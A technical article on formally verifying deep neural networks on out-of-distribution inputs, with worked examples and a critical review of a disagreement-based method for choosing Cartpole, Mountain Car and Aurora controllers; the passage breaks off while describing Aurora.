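# Formal verification of deep neural networks on inputs outside their training distribution

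## What a verifier decides, and what counts as out of distribution

Formal verification of a neural network means proving, by computer, that the network behaves as specified on every input in a given set. A program called a verifier either completes the proof or returns an input on which the network violates the specification. Testing cannot provide such a proof because it covers only the inputs that somebody ran, and a network that takes real numbers has infinitely many others.

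A deep neural network is a function built from layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a finite set of examples. It doesn't directly constrain the network's outputs on inputs unlike those examples, and the network often performs worse on them. An input is out of distribution (OOD) if the process that generated the training data would rarely or never produce it, such as a night scene for a vision system trained on daytime pictures.

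Most verification work has stayed close to known test inputs. Attempts to use verifiers on inputs further away are newer and fewer. One starting point is *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2023 conference paper and proposes choosing among independently trained networks by how far they can disagree.

### The query and its two answers

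A verification query consists of a network N, a precondition P and a postcondition Q. The precondition constrains the inputs to search. The postcondition constrains the output and normally describes a violation of the property the designer wants. The verifier searches for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. If one exists, the answer is SAT (satisfiable) and the verifier returns x as a counterexample. If none exists, the answer is UNSAT (unsatisfiable), and the desired property holds for every input that meets the precondition.

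In a toy example from Amir and colleagues, a small network with two inputs should output less than 25 whenever both inputs are non-negative. The precondition is that both inputs are at least 0, and the postcondition is the negation of this requirement, that the output is at least 25. The verifier returns SAT with the input (1, 3), on which the network outputs 26. Anyone can confirm this by running the network once. An UNSAT result can't be checked this quickly, because it covers infinitely many inputs.

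A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown".

### How a verifier reaches an answer

Verification is difficult because the functions between the layers are non-linear. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which has two linear phases. It is active when it passes its input through unchanged and inactive when it outputs 0. Once the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear, and standard solvers for linear constraints can answer the query quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, so a practical verifier has to avoid checking them all.

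The verifier first uses the precondition to compute, layer by layer, an interval that is certain to contain each neuron's input. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes three cases. If the interval lies above zero, the ReLU is active on the whole input set. If its upper end is at or below zero, the ReLU is inactive on the whole set. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, meaning that the bounds rule out neither phase.

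A network with two hidden neurons shows how a sound bound can fail to settle a query. Let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 1), let the output be f(x) = a − b, and let x range over [0, 3]. The query is whether the output can reach 2. Interval arithmetic puts a in [0, 3]. The input to b lies in [−1, 2], so b lies in [0, 2]. The output f(x) therefore lies in [0 − 2, 3 − 0] = [−2, 3]. This interval includes 2, so the query remains open.

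The bound is loose because the calculation treats a and b as unrelated. An output of 3 would need a = 3, which requires x = 3, and b = 0, which requires x ≤ 1, so it is impossible. A verifier can fix this by splitting at x = 1, where b changes phase, and carrying formulas in x instead of numbers.

| Inputs | a | b | Plain intervals | Formula in x | Range from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 3] | active | unstable | [−2, 3] | none that is linear throughout | – |
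| [0, 1] | active | inactive | [0, 1] | x | [0, 1] |
| [1, 3] | active | active | [−1, 3] | x − (x − 1) = 1 | exactly 1 |

The true range is therefore [0, 1], and the answer is UNSAT. The split alone was not enough on the right-hand piece, where plain intervals still give [−1, 3] even though both neurons have a fixed phase. A verifier restricted to intervals could keep splitting. On any piece of length w inside [1, 3], the interval bound is [1 − w, 1 + w], so pieces shorter than 1 are enough to settle the query, and repeated halving produces four such pieces. This takes negligible computation with one input, but with d inputs, cutting every side into four makes 4ᵈ boxes.

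The bounds get looser as networks get deeper. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to use plain intervals instead of symbolic bounds for part of the computation in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). On digit classifiers from a verification competition, this moved the output bounds by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

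Symbolic methods can also handle an unstable neuron without splitting, but the bounds may be looser. CROWN, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin summarise, encloses the ReLU function between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is λz for some slope λ between 0 and 1. In the example, z = x − 1 lies in [−1, 2], so the upper line for b is 2x/3. Hence f(x) ≥ x − 2x/3 = x/3, which is never negative on [0, 3]. The upper bound on f depends on λ. With λ = 1 it is f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1, and with λ = 0 it is only f(x) ≤ x ≤ 3. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. In this small network, the right slope recovers the range [0, 1] without a split. On larger networks a gap usually remains at many neurons, and then the verifier has to branch.

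*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) described the common procedure, branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems and splits them one at a time, either by cutting the input set in two or by fixing an unstable ReLU as active in one copy and inactive in the other. It recomputes the bounds for each part and discards any part whose bounds rule out a violation. If it finds a concrete violating input, it stops and returns SAT. If the list becomes empty, it returns UNSAT. Cutting the input set works well with a few inputs but takes a lot of computation for images, where Bunel and colleagues got better results by splitting on ReLUs.

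Splitting on a neuron does not automatically improve the bounds, because linear bound propagation handles each neuron separately. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains the current fix, β-CROWN, which builds the split constraint into the bound through an extra multiplier. A graphics processor then evaluates many subproblems in parallel.

Two other families of methods use general kinds of solver. Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. For a neuron with input z and output y, four inequalities (y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)) then reproduce the ReLU exactly. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a search over yes-or-no choices with a procedure for arithmetic. A naive SMT approach enumerates the combinations of ReLU phases (active or inactive). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) delays choosing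 phases by extending the simplex method for linear constraints. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, and repairs these violations one at a time. It splits on a ReLU only after five repairs, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs fixed the phases of all the others. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex is also a form of branch and bound.

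These algorithms' guarantees hold in exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, because exact fractions were too slow. They monitored the rounding error and left guaranteeing soundness to future work.

### Why wide domains cost more than small balls

Researchers most often verify local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if it assigns the same label to every input within distance ε of x. Distance usually means the largest change to any single coordinate, so these inputs form a small box around x, though the literature calls it a ball. The property became popular because small, deliberate changes to an image can flip a classifier's answer.

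Small balls are also easier to verify. In the two-neuron example, on the ball of radius 0.1 around x = 2, the input to a lies in [1.9, 2.1] and the input to b in [0.9, 1.1]. Both neurons are active throughout, so the network is linear there. On [0, 3], one neuron is unstable. On [−1, 3], both are unstable, which gives four combinations of phases, one of which (a inactive, b active) the verifier can rule out as impossible.

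A wide domain leaves more neurons undecided and also makes the approximation at each of them coarser, because the two lines around an unstable ReLU move apart as the interval grows. At z = 0 the upper line is −ul/(u − l) above the true value. For b, this gap is 2/3 on [0, 3] but only 0.05 on [0.9, 1.1], where b is still unstable.

Katz and colleagues measured how proof time grew with the radius of the input region on a 300-ReLU network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. At one test point, proving local robustness took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05, 4,344 at 0.075 and 14,560 at 0.1. A tenfold increase in radius multiplied the time by more than 2,400. The verifier timed out on a separate property that covered a large region of the input space.

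The trend applies to proofs, but a wider domain can also make a query easier, because it may contain a counterexample that ends the search. At another of their test points, the verifier took 609 seconds to prove robustness at radius 0.025 but 24 seconds to find a counterexample at radius 0.05. Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that hard properties often remain infeasible to verify on a reasonable computing budget.

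### NP-completeness

Some of this computation is unavoidable in the worst case. Katz and colleagues stated that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete when the constraints on inputs and outputs are linear. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer can be checked quickly using a short certificate. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. For a clause that joins three statements q₁, q₂ and q₃ by "or", each either 0 (false) or 1 (true), the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one statement is true, and 0 otherwise. The formula has a solution exactly when the sum of these outputs can equal the number of clauses.

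*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. One gap was that Katz and colleagues had used the violating input itself as the certificate, without showing that some violating input can be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead used the phases of the ReLUs as the certificate. Once a phase is guessed for each ReLU, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Verification therefore takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. The paper also showed that the problem is already NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output, so considering only shallow networks does not avoid the hardness.

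Unless P = NP, no verifier can answer every query in time polynomial in the size of the network. This theorem does not predict how long a particular trained network will take to verify, or explain why wide domains take longer. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that verification is hard on every input set that contains a ball, however small, since a network can be built with all its kinks inside that ball. The advantage of small balls is therefore empirical and depends on the networks people actually train, in which few ReLUs change phase close to a typical input.

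Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that, under a standard assumption about randomised computation, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every starting network, even after random noise of a fixed size is added to every weight. The worst-case difficulty of verification therefore doesn't depend on networks having exactly chosen weights. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

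### Sets, distributions and two kinds of unfamiliar input

A precondition describes an input domain, written Ψ, which is a set. A distribution also specifies how probable the inputs in a set are. A verifier handles only sets, so it does not represent the probabilities that "out of distribution" refers to.

If the answer over Ψ is UNSAT, no input in Ψ violates the property, so the property holds under every distribution on Ψ. Nobody has to predict how conditions will shift, as long as the inputs stay inside Ψ. Amir and colleagues aim for this kind of generalisation. A SAT answer shows that a counterexample exists but doesn't show how often it would occur, which could be daily or never.

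A domain and a training distribution can also overlap only partly. Engineers call the conditions under which a system should work its operational design domain (ODD). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the ODD from what a model has learned, using the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may be unfamiliar to the model because the training set held few pictures of it. The rare sign matters more for verification because the designers have promised that the system will cope with it.

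Unfamiliar inputs also differ in whether they have a correct label. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes covariate shift, where inputs look different but the set of possible labels stays the same, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) gives the example of a driving system trained in sunny weather. The classifier should still label a car in snow as a car. If it has no class for deer, however, none of its labels is correct for a deer, and the system should reject the input.

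Researchers use the term "out of distribution" (OOD) inconsistently. Those who build OOD detectors often reserve it for new classes. *COOkeD* (2025), for instance, counts a familiar class under strange lighting as in-distribution because the classifier should handle it. The distinction matters for verification because it determines the postcondition, the property the verifier must prove. For the car in snow, which is a familiar class, any label other than "car" is a violation, while for the deer, which is a new class, any confident answer is.

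### The missing specification

An OOD query needs a set of inputs and a definition of correct output. Local robustness takes both from a known example, using a ball around it as the input set and its label as the correct output. Neither choice works once the radius is large. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the uniformly grey image whose pixels all equal 0.5. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog both had to keep their labels at that radius, a classifier would have to label the grey image both cat and dog. This requirement is contradictory, so no classifier can meet it.

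Inputs away from the training data usually have no labels, so someone has to decide which inputs to check and what counts as correct on them. For example, suppose the two-neuron network's training examples all had x between 0 and 1, with the target output equal to x. The network is correct on all of them. If the query is whether its output ever differs from x by more than 0.1 on [0, 3], the answer is SAT, because at x = 2 the output is 1. This is a serious error if the task was to copy the input, but the network is right everywhere if the task was to copy the input and cap it at 1. The training data fit both tasks equally well. A verifier can check the network against either task, but it can't determine which one was intended.

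A verifier can also return unhelpful counterexamples if it searches the wrong set of inputs. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) asked whether a classifier of handwritten digits ever labels an image 0 or 9 with low confidence. When the search was not restricted to realistic images, it returned meaningless noise. Those counterexamples are valid, but we learn little from them about how the classifier treats handwriting. Searching only near known images would remove the noise, but the results would again depend on a data set, which the wider search was meant to avoid.

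These problems help explain why the field has kept to small balls for so long. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes that writing a functional specification for a learned model is often impractical, if not impossible, whereas local robustness is always well defined. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried an alternative, global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs, anywhere, to produce similar outputs. It needs no labels, but the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once over an unrestricted domain, and they could verify it only on small networks.

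Work on OOD inputs has tried several substitutes for the missing label:

- Agreement between networks. Several networks trained independently on the same task should give similar outputs throughout the domain. The method assumes that networks which agree everywhere tend to be right.
- Low confidence. On images that belong to none of the known classes, the classifier must not be sure of any label. This suits inputs with no right answer, and would be the wrong demand for a car in snow.
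- An unchanged label under a learned shift. A generative model, a network that produces realistic inputs from a few variables, learns how images vary between conditions, and the classifier must keep its label across that variation. The result is only as good as the learned model of the shift.
- A written rule. Where experts can state the right behaviour for a whole range of inputs, as in aircraft collision avoidance, the rule supplies the postcondition and the operating range supplies the precondition.

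## Choosing controllers by their largest disagreement: Cartpole and Mountain Car

When nobody can label the inputs in a domain, agreement between networks may substitute for labels. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a procedure. An engineer trains several networks on the same task, uses a verifier to find the most each pair can disagree on any input in the domain, and discards the networks that disagree most with the others. Amir and colleagues first tried this on controllers, networks that steer a system step by step. Two of their test cases, Cartpole and Mountain Car, are standard exercises in the field.

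### The hypothesis

A neural network's initial weights are random, and so is the order of its training examples. Two networks with the same architecture and data therefore end up computing somewhat different functions. Both may do well on the training distribution and still differ outside it.

Amir and colleagues assume that there are many ways to be wrong on an unfamiliar input but that right answers resemble each other. If so, networks that give similar outputs on such an input are probably right. They call this the Karenina hypothesis, after the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Some older evidence links agreement to accuracy. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites a finding that disagreement between independently trained copies of a model on unlabelled test data accurately estimates their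 test error. That finding concerns average disagreement on familiar inputs, whereas Amir and colleagues use the largest disagreement on unfamiliar ones.

### Two measures of disagreement

Let N₁ and N₂ be two networks that take inputs from the domain Ψ, and let d measure the distance between two outputs. If the output is a single number, d is usually the absolute difference. The pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT) is

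PDT(N₁, N₂) = min { α ≥ 0 : d(N₁(x), N₂(x)) ≤ α for every x in Ψ }.

This is the smallest bound that holds over the whole domain, or equivalently, the largest distance between the two outputs. A PDT near 0 means the networks nearly coincide everywhere in Ψ, while a large PDT means they are far apart on at least one input.

For a pool of k networks, the disagreement score of Nᵢ is its average PDT with the others:

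DS(Nᵢ) = (1/(k − 1)) · Σ PDT(Nᵢ, Nⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i.

### Finding the PDT with a verifier

A verifier checks one network at a time, so Amir and colleagues join the two networks into one. The joined network passes the same input to both halves and outputs both results. It has about twice as many neurons as either original but no additional inputs. The precondition restricts the input to Ψ, normally by giving a range for each coordinate. The postcondition is that the two outputs differ by at least some number α.

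If the verifier returns SAT, it also returns an input on which the networks differ by at least α, so the PDT is at least α. If it returns UNSAT, the networks differ by less than α everywhere in Ψ. As α rises, the result changes from SAT to UNSAT exactly once, so binary search can approximate the PDT. The search starts with the interval from 0 to M, a maximum disagreement that the engineer supplies, and each query tests the midpoint. SAT raises the lower end to the midpoint, and UNSAT lowers the upper end to it. The search stops when the interval is shorter than a chosen tolerance.

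A pool of three small networks on Ψ = [0, 10] shows the whole procedure:

- N₁(x) = ReLU(x)
- N₂(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2)
- N₃(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.1·ReLU(x − 2)

Suppose the training inputs all lie between 0 and 2 and the target output equals the input. All three networks are then exactly right on the training data. Above 2, N₁ continues with slope 1, N₂ with slope 0.5 and N₃ with slope 0.9. With M = 10 and a tolerance of 0.5, the search for the PDT of N₁ and N₂ takes five queries.

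| α | Can the outputs differ by at least α? | Remaining interval for the PDT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | UNSAT | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | SAT, for example at x = 7 | 2.5 to 5 |
| 3.75 | SAT, for example at x = 9.5 | 3.75 to 5 |
| 4.375 | UNSAT | 3.75 to 4.375 |
| 4.0625 | UNSAT | 3.75 to 4.0625 |

The true value is 4, at x = 10, where N₁ outputs 10 and N₂ outputs 6. Searches that take less compute, such as random sampling or following gradients, can also find large disagreements, but only the UNSAT answers prove that no larger ones exist.

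The search can return a value below the true maximum in two cases. First, the published algorithm returns the last α it tested, which may be slightly too low if that query was SAT. A user who wants a proved bound should keep the upper end of the interval instead. Second, if M is smaller than the true PDT, every answer is SAT and the search converges to M, which is too low. One extra query at α = M would reveal this problem.

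Joining the networks lets an ordinary verifier handle the query, but it can be inefficient. In the example, N₁ ranges over [0, 10] and N₂ over [0, 6]. A method that bounds the two outputs separately can show only that N₁ − N₂ lies between −6 and 10, although it lies between 0 and 4. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of this loss by tracking the difference between the networks layer by layer. The paper's tool is faster than general verifiers when the two networks have similar weights, as when one is a pruned copy of the other, with some weights deleted. Networks that start from different random weights may not have similar weights after training, even if they compute nearly the same function.

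Teuber and colleagues note that finding an input on which two ReLU networks differ by more than a given amount is NP-complete, as is verifying a single network.

### Removing the networks that disagree most

A pool of k networks has k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The procedure computes the PDT of every pair once and stores the results in a table. In each round, it uses the table to calculate the remaining networks' disagreement scores, without new queries, and removes the 25% of networks with the highest scores. It stops when the remaining scores are nearly equal or after a set number of rounds.

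For the three-network pool, the table is as follows.

| | PDT with N₁ | PDT with N₂ | PDT with N₃ | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁ | – | 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| N₂ | 4 | – | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| N₃ | 0.8 | 3.2 | – | 2.0 |

N₂ has the highest score, so the procedure removes it (a quarter of three networks, rounded up, is one). N₁ and N₃ then both score 0.8. When only two networks remain, each one's score is the PDT between them, so their scores are always equal and the method can't rank them.

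In the first round, N₃ scores better than N₁ because its outputs lie between those of the other two networks. But if the task is to copy the input, N₁ is exactly right and N₃ is wrong for every input above 2. The score measures how central a network is in its pool and doesn't depend on the correct output. If the intended function had been the one N₂ computes, which also fits all the training data, the procedure would have removed the only correct network.

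The method can also remove a correct network before two incorrect ones with similar errors. If the factor in N₃ is 0.4 instead of 0.1, N₃ resembles N₂. The PDT between N₁ and N₃ becomes 3.2, and the PDT between N₂ and N₃ becomes 0.8. N₁ then has the highest score, 3.6, so the method removes it first. The hypothesis therefore requires the incorrect networks to be wrong in different ways.

Amir and colleagues tested two other removal rules. One sorts the scores, finds the largest gap between neighbouring scores and removes every network above the gap. In the original toy pool the sorted scores are 3.6, 2.4 and 2.0, so this rule also removes N₂. The other, a combined rule, applies either the 25% rule or the largest-gap rule, whichever removes more networks in that round.

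### A distance that depends on the direction of the action

In Cartpole and Mountain Car, the controller outputs one number. Its sign gives the direction of the push and its size gives the strength. Amir and colleagues point out that good and bad controllers may differ in direction as well as in strength. When the cart is at the edge of its platform, for instance, a push one way ends the run and a push the other way saves it. For these two tasks they therefore replaced the plain difference with a distance that has a condition on the outputs:

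D₊ = the largest |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| over inputs in Ψ where both outputs are at least 0,

D₋ = the largest |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| over inputs in Ψ where both outputs are at most 0.

The distance between the controllers is the smaller of D₊ and D₋.

Taken literally, this definition leaves out every input on which the controllers push in opposite directions, which is the kind of disagreement that motivated it. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = −x on [−1, 1] push in opposite directions everywhere except at x = 0, and their outputs differ by 2 at both ends. But only x = 0 meets either condition, and both outputs are 0 there, so the distance is 0.

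Taking the smaller of the two values can also hide disagreement. In the toy pool, the outputs are all at most 0 only at x = 0, where they are equal, so D₋ is 0 for every pair and every network would get the same score.

A small distance of this kind therefore proves less than a small ordinary PDT. It shows that, for at least one of the two directions, the controllers apply similar force wherever neither pushes the opposite way. It does not bound their disagreement on the other inputs in Ψ, so the case for the method in these two tasks depends on how the selected controllers performed in tests.

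### Cartpole

In Cartpole, a cart with an upright pole on top moves along a platform, and the controller has to keep the pole from falling. At each step the controller receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and outputs an acceleration. It learns by reinforcement learning. After each action, the simulated environment returns a new state and a reward, and training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. A run ends when the cart leaves the platform, the pole falls or 500 steps have passed.

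Amir and colleagues trained 16 controllers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Each had two hidden layers, with 32 and 16 ReLUs. During training, the platform ran from −2.4 to 2.4, and the cart started almost motionless near the middle. All 16 controllers earned high rewards under these conditions.

The unfamiliar domain widened the range of cart positions from ±2.4 to ±10. Separate queries covered positions from −10 to −2.4 and from 2.4 to 10, and the PDT of a pair of controllers was the larger of the two results. The cart's velocity ranged over [−2.18, 2.66], the pole's angle over [−0.23, 0.23] and the pole's angular velocity over [−1.3, 1.22]. The tolerance was 1.

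The verifier was Marabou, which is sound and complete. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), it began as a new implementation of the Reluplex algorithm. Cartpole took 48,000 queries, half for each side of the platform. Every query finished within 12 hours on a single processor with at most 2 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen networks form 120 pairs, so the average was 200 queries per pair on each side. Repeated halving should need far fewer, since ten halvings shrink an interval about a thousandfold. The count is more consistent with a scan through evenly spaced values of α, which would find the same PDT with more computation.

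Amir and colleagues simulated all 16 controllers on 20,000 unfamiliar instances to find out which ones coped. In these instances, the cart started near the middle of a platform that covered only one of the new stretches. They counted a controller as good if its average reward reached 250. Five controllers passed and eleven failed, most of them with rewards below 100. The selection procedure, which had not used these results, ran for seven rounds and kept three controllers, all among the five good ones. The two alternative removal rules each kept two of those three.

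The procedure probably ended with three controllers because of rounding more than agreement. If each round removes a quarter of the pool, rounded down, 16 controllers become 12, then 9, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, which takes the seven rounds that Amir and colleagues report. A quarter of three rounds down to zero, so the procedure then has to stop, however much the last three disagree.

The test also depended on the edges of the platform, which were not part of the queries and are not an input to the controller. The same four input values can describe a cart in the middle of a platform from 2.4 to 10 or a cart well to the right on a platform from −10 to 10. A controller that always steers back towards position 0 could do well on the longer platform but let the cart roll off the inner edge of the shorter one. The PDTs would be identical, because only the simulation includes the edges. Which controllers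 count as good therefore depends on the test scenario as well as on the input domain.

### Mountain Car

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on one of the hills. The controller receives the car's position and velocity and outputs a force. It gets a small penalty at each step and a large reward for reaching the flag. A run ends when the car reaches the flag or after 300 steps. Amir and colleagues again trained 16 controllers, this time with hidden layers of 64 and 16 ReLUs, and all 16 did well under the training conditions.

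During training, the car started on the left of the valley floor at low or zero speed, with the flag at position 0.45. In the harder setting, it started on the right, moving fast to the left, with the flag at 0.9. The 10,080 queries covered positions from −2.4 to 0.9 and velocities from −0.4 to 0.134, with a tolerance of 0.5. Each query finished within an hour.

Four controllers failed in the harder setting and 12 succeeded. Amir and colleagues report that their method kept five, numbers 2, 4, 8, 10 and 15, all of them good. But in their appendix, the 25% rule kept 8, 10 and 15, while each of the other two rules kept 2, 4 and 15. The five in the main text are these two sets combined, so a single run seems to have kept only three.

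| | Cartpole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per controller | 4 | 2 |
| ReLUs per controller | 48 | 80 |
| Verifier queries | 48,000 | 10,080 |
| Controllers that failed on unfamiliar inputs | 11 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Controllers kept | 3, all good | 5, all good |
| Good controllers discarded | 2 of 5 | 7 of 12 |
| Chance that a random choice of the same size is all good (own calculation) | 1.8% | 18% |

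### Comparison with a random choice

The last row of the table gives the chance of picking only good controllers at random, a baseline that Amir and colleagues do not report. In Cartpole, only 10 of the 560 possible sets of three from the 16 controllers are all good, or 1.8%. In Mountain Car, 792 of the 4,368 possible sets of five are all good, or 18%. If a single run really kept three, the chance rises to 39%. The Cartpole result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the original Mountain Car result is weak evidence because most of the 16 controllers were good to begin with.

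Amir and colleagues recognised this problem and reran the selection on smaller Mountain Car pools. They kept the four bad controllers and tried every subset of the good ones at several sizes. The table shows how often all the surviving controllers were good. The random baseline is again a separate calculation. It assumes that three controllers survive, which is the number the 25% rule gives when rounded down.

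| Pool | Number of pools | All survivors good, 25% rule | All survivors good, largest-gap rule | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 4 bad | 66 | 98% | 100% | 33% |
| 8 good, 4 bad | 495 | 85% | 98% | 25% |
| 6 good, 4 bad | 924 | 59% | 91% | 17% |
| 4 good, 4 bad | 495 | 25% | 76% | 7% |
| 2 good, 4 bad | 66 | 0% (corrected) | 47% | 0% |

The corrected entry is for the smallest pools under the 25% rule. The published table lists all 66 of these runs as ending with only good controllers, but the same row gives a 54% chance that a randomly picked survivor is good. These can't both be true. If three controllers survive from a pool with only two good ones, at least one survivor must be bad. The entries for successful and unsuccessful runs were probably swapped.

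The method beat the random baseline in every row where success was possible, but it kept bad controllers in many runs. With equal numbers of good and bad controllers, the 25% rule left at least one bad controller in three-quarters of the pools, and the largest-gap rule did so in about a quarter. The roughly 2,000 reruns are not independent tests, because they all reuse the same four bad controllers and draw on the same 12 good ones.

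In Cartpole, by contrast, the selection worked even though good controllers were a clear minority. The difference may be due to how strongly the bad controllers disagreed with each other. Among the discarded Cartpole controllers, pairs of bad ones had an average PDT of 8.44, against 4 for pairs of good ones. In Mountain Car the averages were 2.08 and 1.39, a gap not much larger than the tolerance of 0.5. The selection can find a minority of good controllers if the bad ones disagree strongly with each other, but this is harder when the bad ones agree nearly as much as the good ones do.

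### The cost of discarding good controllers

The procedure discarded two of the five good controllers in Cartpole and seven of the 12 in Mountain Car (nine, if a single run kept three). This matters little to an engineer who needs only one controller and can easily train more, but it matters more if training takes a lot of time or compute, or if the discarded controllers include the best one. The score does not prevent the latter, as N₁ in the toy pool shows.

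In both tasks, Amir and colleagues had a simulator of the unfamiliar conditions, which they used to establish which controllers were good. Anyone with such a simulator could choose more directly by keeping the controllers that performed best in it, although only the PDTs cover the whole domain. Choosing by disagreement would be most useful when engineers know the possible range of inputs but can't reproduce the new conditions or measure success in them. Cartpole and Mountain Car aren't such cases, but their simulators make it possible to check the selection afterwards.

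### What the bounds prove

With the ordinary distance, an UNSAT answer proves that two networks stay within α of each other across Ψ, but not that either is correct. If a separate proof showed that N₁ is always within δ of the right output, N₂ would always be within α + δ of it. Without such a bound, two networks can agree perfectly and both be wrong by any amount. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot guarantee that the selected networks are correct or generalise.

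Disagreement gives firmer information. If two networks differ by α on an input that has only one correct output, at least one of them is wrong by α/2 or more. A SAT answer therefore proves that at least one of the pair is wrong and gives an input where the error occurs, but it doesn't identify which network is at fault. The procedure attributes the error to the network that disagrees more with the rest of the pool, and this step depends on the hypothesis.

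The bounds also apply only to a single step. A Cartpole run can last 500 steps, and each action changes the next state. Two controllers whose outputs always differ only slightly can therefore reach quite different states, and one may drop the pole while the other keeps it up. Proving that a controller never drops the pole would require a model of the cart's motion, which these queries don't contain.

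Amir and colleagues list several limitations, including the method's assumption that a task has a single solution. Many control tasks can be solved in more than one way, and a controller with a sound but unusual strategy will have large PDTs with the others and may be removed. If the pool were split between two good strategies, every network in it would score poorly.

The method also assumes that the engineer knows the range of every input in advance. This assumption is reasonable for the position of a cart, but much harder to meet when another network produces the inputs, since its outputs may have no obvious physical limits. Even with known ranges, choosing a suitable distance function can take knowledge of the field. For some experiments, Amir and colleagues took the ranges from simulations of the networks they had already trained. These ranges cover the states that the simulations reached,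 and the proofs do not extend to states outside the ranges.

The remaining limitations come from the verifier. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the pool size, but each query is hard enough to limit the size of the networks. The controllers here had 48 and 80 ReLUs, so the joined networks had 96 and 160, which is small even by 2017 standards. Complete verifiers of this kind also require networks built from piecewise-linear functions such as the ReLU, which rules out smooth activation functions.

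## Aurora: choosing an internet congestion controller, with and without a verifier

Amir and colleagues tried their selection method on a third controller, Aurora, which decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. This task is more practical than the Cartpole and Mountain Car exercises. Aurora has 30 inputs, compared with Cartpole's four and Mountain Car's two, and its simulated training covers only simple computer networks. Amir and colleagues also tested, on all their tasks, whether methods that need less computation could replace the verifier.

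### What Aurora does

Data crosses the internet in packets. If senders transmit more packets than a link can carry, the excess waits in a buffer, and once the buffer is full the link discards packets. If senders transmit too slowly, they waste capacity. A sender gets no direct report of how much capacity is free, so it has to infer this from the receiver's acknowledgements. A congestion controller is the program that sets the sending rate.

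*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2018) introduced Aurora. Part of the motivation was that TCP CUBIC, the default controller in Linux, halves its rate after any packet loss, which leaves much of the capacity unused on a link that drops 1% of packets at random. Losses from congestion grow with the sending rate and random losses do not, so a controller that uses recent history can learn to tell them apart.

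Aurora divides time into short intervals and computes three statistics for each one:

- The latency gradient is the rate at which the packets' delay is changing.
- The latency ratio is the average delay divided by the lowest average delay seen so far on the connection.
- The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged.

The network receives these statistics for the last ten intervals, 30 inputs in all, and outputs one number, a. If a is positive or zero, the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025a. If a is negative, it divides its rate by 1 − 0.025a. For example, an output of −10 divides the rate by 1.25, and an output of −2 by 1.05. The reward during training is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent.

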